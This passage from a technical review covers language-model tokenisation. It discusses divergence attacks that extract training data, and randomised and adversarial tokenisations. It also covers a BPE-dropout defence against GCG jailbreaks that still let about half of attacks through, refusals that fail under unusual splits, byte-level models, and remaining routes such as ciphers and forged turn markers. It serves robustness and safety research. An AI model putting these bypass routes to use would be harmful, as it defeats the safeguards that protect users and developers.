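Google's Gemini models also diverge. Nasr and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 answers, and that 0.35% of the tokens in those answers came from training text, which they traced to 23 documents. Google's report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives divergence rates of about 69% for two Gemini 2.0 Flash models and 59% for the 2.5 family. About 0.2% of the diverged text was memorised, and Google found no personal information in it.

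The tests may have differed in detail, but they provide no evidence that the newer models were better at repeating a word. Google reports that these models memorise much less than earlier ones, which would reduce leaks no matter how often they diverge. Removing duplicate documents from the training data can reduce memorisation, but Nasr and colleagues found that it helped only slightly in the Pythia models, perhaps because the method used there missed many duplicates.

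Anyone who can send text to a model can ask it to repeat a word, but few people do so by accident. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* estimates that people had used ChatGPT for over a billion hours, apparently without anyone noticing how much training data it could reveal.

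## What happens when the tokeniser is varied, replaced or removed

The tokeniser contributes to many of the failures described so far, but so do the training data, the surrounding software and the model itself. To find out how much the tokeniser matters, researchers have trained models on randomly varied tokenisations, compared models that differ only in their tokeniser, and built models that read bytes instead of tokens. Most of these experiments measure mistakes on ordinary questions, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about refusals.

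### Splitting words at random

If a tokeniser always splits a word the same way, the model is never trained on the other possible splits. BPE-dropout, introduced in *BPE-Dropout* (2019), exposes the model to them by randomly skipping merges. At each step, the tokeniser lists the possible merges, drops each with probability *p*, and applies the highest-priority merge that remains. It stops when none remains.

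The word "lowest" from the toy dictionary starts as l o w e s t ·, and the tokeniser can first join either "e" and "s" or "l" and "o". If it skips each merge with probability *p* = 0.1, it skips both 1% of the time and leaves the word in single letters. The tokeniser usually still produces "low" and "est·", but sometimes a mixture such as "low", "e", "s", "t" and "·". Developers normally use *p* = 0.1 in training and *p* = 0 afterwards, so users' text still becomes canonical tokens.

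*StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that takes the tokeniser's output, picks a token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that together spell the same text, and repeats. The developer sets α, the number of splits per canonical token. For example, a text of 20 tokens gets 10 splits if α = 0.5. The method doesn't use the merge rules, so it works with any tokeniser, and developers can apply it during pre-training or to a finished model.

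Steger and colleagues found two flaws in the way StochasTok samples tokenisations. The first is a bias towards some tokenisations over others. Suppose StochasTok has split a token into two pieces, and the first piece can be split further in one way and the second in four. It picks each piece with probability 1/2, so the one tokenisation that splits the first piece has probability 1/2, while each of the four that split the second has probability 1/8.

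StochasTok also cannot reach some tokenisations, because it splits one token in two at a time. In one example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution", which together spell "revolution". To split "revolution" into these three tokens, StochasTok would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary.

Uniform sampling avoids both flaws by making every tokenisation equally likely. A sampler can do this with the counts *N*(*i*) from the first section. It starts at the end of the text and chooses the last token *t* with probability *N*(*i* − |*t*|) / *N*(*i*), then repeats this for the text that remains. With the toy vocabulary for "revolution", it chooses the whole word with probability 1/9, and "ution" or "n" with probability 4/9 each. After "ution" or "n", it later chooses between "ol" and two single letters, and between "re" and two single letters, each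 with probability 1/2. Each of these eight tokenisations therefore has probability 4/9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, the same as the whole word.

Steger and colleagues built two samplers on this principle. StochasTok-Uni distributes splits among the tokens as StochasTok does, then chooses uniformly among the ways to split each token into the resulting number of pieces. Uniform-K chooses uniformly among all tokenisations of the text at a fixed distance from the canonical one, so its tokens can cross canonical token boundaries.

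### Does training on varied tokens help?

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on a word game, with questions such as which of four words is the shortest or contains a given letter most often. After fine-tuning on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0% of canonically tokenised questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 points, to about 64%, when they drew each question's tokenisation uniformly from all possible ones. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with the same switch from canonical to random tokenisation after fine-tuning on varied tokenisations.

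| Sampler used in fine-tuning | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the loss once training included one split for every two tokens. Accuracy on canonical questions stayed between 93.6% and 96.2%. The task probably explains the small gains in the last column, since smaller tokens also helped a model count letters in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

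The game is also unusually sensitive to tokenisation. When Steger and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, uniformly sampled tokens lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points on the game but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six common benchmarks.

These results are much better than those of Ghosh and Jyothi, whose multilingual fine-tuning barely narrowed the gap between canonical and random tokens. Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training questions, each in ten tokenisations. They also tested the model on the same narrow kind of English question it was trained on, while Ghosh and Jyothi tested science questions in many languages. The two studies suggest that a model can learn to handle varied tokens on a particular task, but not that a short round of training makes it robust in general.

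Varying the tokens during pre-training was less effective and made the model worse at predicting canonical text. Steger and colleagues pre-trained a model with only 50 million parameters, with and without StochasTok. At α = 0.5, StochasTok lowered perplexity on similarly split text from 475 to 30 but raised it on canonical text from 30 to 53. The model had learned to assign more probability to non-canonical tokens, which left less for canonical ones. In fine-tuning, a developer can avoid this by varying the tokens of the question but keeping those of the answer canonical.

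### Worst-case tokenisations

An automated search for the most damaging tokenisation lowered the canonically fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy on the word game from 94% to 6.1%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because the search selects tokenisations that produce wrong answers. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, the model answered 69.6% correctly under the same search. The remaining weakness had looked smaller in tests with random tokenisations, where the average loss of accuracy had almost disappeared.

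StochasTok protected the model less well than the two uniform samplers did, which Steger and colleagues attribute in the main text to its less even sampling. A follow-up experiment in their appendix suggests a different cause. The model became more robust when they let StochasTok split a token into three pieces at once, which kept the sampling uneven but let it reach more tokenisations. Robustness did not improve significantly when they made the sampling even but restricted it to the tokenisations that ordinary StochasTok can reach. The range of tokenisations therefore seems to matter more than how evenly they are sampled. The advantage appeared only when the search covered a wider range of tokenisations or began from a random one.

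BPE-dropout also made models more robust, but the amount of variation is harder to control. With *p* = 0.5, 50,000 samples of a single sentence contained between 6 and 44 splits, averaging 22.4. With *p* = 0.25, the average was 3.0. A developer who chooses *p* without measuring the splits may train on much more or much less variation than intended.

Solved examples in the prompt helped less than fine-tuning, though they require no change to the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.3% on randomly tokenised questions from the word game after ten examples in canonical tokens, and 81.8% when the examples were in StochasTok's tokens. Gains on the six other benchmarks were smaller. Under adversarial search, five examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to about 50%, still almost 40 points lower than on canonical questions. This is a large improvement for so little effort, though Steger and colleagues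 call the protection mild.

### What the formal result proves

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a change of tokens can alter a model's output. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position given by its number. Replacing one token with another changes two entries in the list, a change of length √2, so replacing *k* tokens changes the whole input by at most √(2*k*). The embedding table can enlarge this by at most a factor ‖*W*‖, called its norm, and the rest of the network by at most a factor *C*. Therefore

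change in output ≤ √2 × ‖*W*‖ × *C* × √*k*.

For example, the bound doubles when *k* rises from 2 to 8. The factor *C* depends on the length of the embeddings and on the weights of the later parts of the network. The result applies to a one-layer model, which is far simpler than the models in the experiments.

The theorem does not prove Steger and colleagues' claim that varied tokenisation reduces a model's sensitivity. The bound applies to any weights, whether or not tokenisation was varied during training, and the proof does not show that varying it makes the weights' contribution smaller.

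The proof also treats a new tokenisation as a replacement of tokens in place, so the theorem fits substitutions better than splits. Splitting "revolution" into four tokens moves every later token three places along, so the two sequences can differ in many more positions than the edit distance suggests.

Steger and colleagues found more direct support by measuring the model's internal representations. For each of 1,000 common English words, they compared the representation of the canonical tokenisation with those of 50 alternative tokenisations. Fine-tuning on varied tokenisations brought these representations closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while fine-tuning on canonical tokenisations did not.

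All these tests used multiple-choice questions, which Steger and colleagues name as a limitation. A model that answers such questions correctly when they are written in unfamiliar tokens may not refuse a harmful request written the same way.

### Varying the tokens at run time

Random splitting can also defend a model that is already in use. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this against attacks such as GCG, which add an optimised string of text to a harmful request. An attacker finds the string by testing how the model responds to particular tokens, so splitting those tokens might stop the string from working. The study applied BPE-dropout to the whole prompt and found that *p* = 0.4 worked best on two of the three models. The table gives the attack success rates at that setting.

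| Model | Attack, canonical tokens | Attack, random splits | Plain request, canonical tokens | Plain request, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence reduced the attack's success on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the requests still succeeded. Falcon complied with most plain harmful requests, so there were few refusals to protect. Having ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt worked much better, reducing attack success to 5% on Vicuna and 33% on Guanaco, about the same as for plain harmful requests.

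Random splitting also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Vicuna's score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. The extra tokens also take up space in the model's context. An attack string adapted to the splitting did no better than the original, but it had been optimised without the defence in place, so this was not a strong test.

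A more serious drawback is that random splitting, which can disrupt attacks that depend on exact tokens, can also weaken refusals. It raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 6% to 11%. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* concluded that instruction tuning had taught the models to refuse harmful prompts only when the prompts were tokenised normally. *Adversarial Tokenization* later tested this weakness directly by searching for tokenisations that weaken refusals.

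The 2023 study suggested using BPE-dropout in fine-tuning so that models would learn to refuse harmful requests however the text was split. Steger and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because training on varied tokenisation protected accuracy without harming performance on canonical tokens. But it may be harder to teach models to refuse only harmful requests. When *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* added misspelled harmful requests to safety training, most models either remained vulnerable or began to refuse many harmless questions. A test of varied tokenisation in refusal training would therefore need to measure over-refusal as well as attack success.

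### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Existing models differ in size, architecture and training data as well as tokeniser, so comparing them cannot show which tokeniser is better. *TokSuite* therefore trained 14 base models of about 1 billion parameters, each with a different tokeniser but the same architecture, training settings and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same embedding in both models.

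The study then tested the models on about 5,000 questions, most of them variants of 40 simple multiple-choice questions in five languages. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that occur in real text, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard, leaving out accents or using styled Unicode letters. The measure of fragility is

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions.

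The table shows the results for some of the tokenisers. Noise includes typos, spacing errors, look-alike characters and mistakes from scanned text.

| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
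| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 14% | 16% | 23% | 57% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

Noise did more damage in the other languages than in English. *TokSuite* gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). If a writer leaves out the space, Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits the phrase into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", and the word "gün" disappears from the token sequence. A model that reads bytes receives the same sequence without the one byte for the space.

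Reading bytes gave ByT5 a clear advantage on English spelling and grammar errors. But it beat the average tokeniser by only one point on English noise, and three conventional tokenisers matched its overall average of 22%. *TokSuite* calls TokenMonster and ByT5 "substantially more robust" than standard methods, but the averages support this claim better for TokenMonster than for ByT5.

TokenMonster did best, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built it from English text. It looks ahead before deciding where to split a word, and treats a word with a space before it much like the same word without one. *TokSuite* suggests that the model therefore receives more consistent token sequences for each word. The experiment cannot confirm that this consistency explains the result, because the tokenisers differ in several ways. TokenMonster's better result also came with lower accuracy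 on the original questions.

Normalisation has a clearer effect. XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC, which replaces styled letters with ordinary ones. Its loss on Unicode styling was only 11%, compared with more than 50% for every other tokeniser. The drawback is that the model cannot see or write the original styling.

*TokSuite* concludes that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training. To test size, the study trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using Llama 3.2's tokeniser. Their average drops were 26%, 26% and 22%. Excluding TokenMonster, the drops for the other 13 tokenisers ranged from 22% to 27%, so the largest model's improvement is almost as big as the gap between the best and worst of them. Size may therefore matter more than the paper concludes, though larger commercial-scale models were only modestly more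 robust.

The token budget is another possible confounder. All 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, but this amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser. A further test, in which four models trained on the same amount of text, found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

Steger and colleagues used the same questions to test whether varying the tokenisation during pre-training also helps with altered text. With this training, their small model's accuracy on altered questions in canonical tokens fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. It rose from 29% to 41% on errors from neighbouring keys but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. Such categories had only about 40 questions each, so chance could account for some of these changes. Training on unusual tokenisations of correctly spelled words does not seem to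 make a model reliably better at handling altered text.

### How models read bytes

A byte model needs no learned vocabulary, since a byte has only 256 possible values. But a Llama 3 token covers 4.4 bytes on average, so a model that processed every byte separately would need more than four times as many steps for the same text. Recent designs therefore group the bytes before the largest part of the network processes them.

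Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, call these groups patches. A small language model first predicts each byte from those before it. Where its uncertainty, measured by the entropy *H*, exceeds a threshold θ, a new patch begins:

*H*(*x*ₜ) > θ.

In the name "George R.R. Martin", the first letter is hard to predict and forms its own patch. The rest of the name is easier to predict and forms a single patch. A second rule starts a patch where entropy jumps by a set amount from one byte to the next.

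A small encoder network turns the bytes of each patch into one internal representation, a large network processes the patches, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The encoder also uses embeddings for runs of three to eight bytes, which help it recognise common sequences. The encoder and decoder work directly with the bytes, so the model has access to the spelling, which a token's number hides.

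H-Net, presented in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to place chunk boundaries as part of its training. A component compares the internal states at neighbouring positions and estimates the probability that a new chunk begins. If the estimate is uncertain, the model blends the new chunk with the previous ones, which reduces the effect of a badly placed boundary.

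Without a further constraint, H-Net could make every byte a separate chunk, which would save nothing, or merge too many bytes and lose information. Training therefore adds the penalty

*L* = *N* / (*N* − 1) × [(*N* − 1)*FG* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)],

where *F* is the fraction of bytes that start a chunk, *G* is the average boundary probability and *N* is the target number of bytes per chunk. With *N* = 6, the penalty is 6 if every byte starts a chunk (*F* = *G* = 1), 1.2 if none does, and 1 at the target of one byte in six. H-Net can also group the chunks again. Two stages that each aim for groups of three give a target of about nine bytes per final chunk, as *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a paper on a later version, explains. Other recent byte-level designs include *Bolmo* (2025) and *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026).

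### Robustness and cost

Pagnoni and colleagues compared their byte model with Llama models of the same size, 8 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. They tested the models on clean text and on text with five kinds of noise. The table gives the accuracy and shows three of the five kinds of noise separately.

| Text | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | Byte model, same data as Llama 3 |
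|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Missing characters | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Repeated characters | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Average of five kinds of noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The byte model scored 7.4 points higher on noisy text than the Llama model trained on the same data, and matched a Llama model trained on about 16 times as much data. But it still scored 16 points lower on noisy text than on clean text. Its advantage was larger on direct spelling tasks, where it scored 99.9% and the Llama model trained on the same data scored 1.1%. Spelling accurately is evidently not enough for a model to handle noisy text as well as clean text.

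*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tested whether extra training could give a token model the same robustness. It converted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters into a byte-level H-Net, then fine-tuned both versions on noisy HellaSwag questions. After ten passes through the training data, the token model still scored 46.6 on text with spaces between the characters, while the byte model had improved from 48.8 to 56.1. The simple correction programs in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* also had the most trouble undoing spaces inside words, so reading bytes may help most with this kind of input.

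Byte models show a similar advantage on program code. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, a byte model with 7 billion parameters solved fewer unaltered programming problems than models with ordinary tokenisers but was more robust to altered ones. Changes to spaces and indentation hardly affected it but sharply reduced the token model's performance. Changes to syntax greatly reduced every model's performance, which suggests that the tokeniser caused much of the damage from spacing changes but not the damage from syntax changes.

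Whether these benefits require more computation or reduce quality is still disputed. With equal computing budgets for training, Pagnoni and colleagues' byte model averaged 61.1% over seven tasks, compared with 60.0% for the Llama model. They estimate that grouping bytes into patches of eight would nearly halve the computation needed to run a model. Patches of this size performed worse than Llama 2's tokens at about 1 billion parameters, but better at 7 billion. The H-Net study also reports better results than a token model with the same computing budget, though byte models without grouping did much worse.

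*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), by contrast, reports that byte models have consistently struggled to match token models in training efficiency and performance, and that leading models still rely almost entirely on tokens. The successful comparisons involve models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether byte models can compete at the scale of the leading systems. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* proposes making training more efficient by using mostly compressed text, such as tokens. The resulting models can still read plain bytes, and they kept most of the byte model's robustness.

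### What removing the tokeniser fixes

A byte model has no long list of rarely used tokens, so it cannot have a glitch token like " SolidGoldMagikarp". It may still have learned little about a rare name, but it receives the name's letters as input. Each text also has only one byte sequence, so there are no alternative tokenisations to choose from.

The grouping of bytes can still vary. Pagnoni and colleagues improved their model's scores by lowering the entropy threshold after training, which produced shorter patches from the same text. Someone who runs the model on their own machine could therefore change how it groups a request, but someone who can only send text would have to change the text to change the grouping.

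Misspellings can also change how bytes are grouped into patches. After an unexpected letter, the next byte is often harder to predict, so an entropy-based model may start more patches within the word. The model still has access to every letter, which probably helps it recover the meaning. Recovering the meaning makes mistakes on ordinary questions less likely, but does not ensure that the model will refuse a harmful request.

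There seems to be no published test of whether byte models refuse harmful requests more reliably when the text is misspelled or broken up. If the safety data contain no broken-up requests, neither a byte model nor a token model has examples to learn from. Best-of-N also succeeds with pictures and recordings, so refusals can fail even when the request does not pass through a text tokeniser. A fair test would give a token model and a byte model the same safety training, then compare their refusals and over-refusals on clean and altered requests.

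Other kinds of unusual input would remain without a tokeniser. A byte model still receives a cipher as the same encoded text and invisible characters as bytes that the user cannot see. Forged turn markers would also still be possible. If a developer reserves extra numbers for the markers, the software must still escape users' text. If the markers consist of ordinary bytes, a forged marker is identical to a real one, so the model has even less information about who is speaking.
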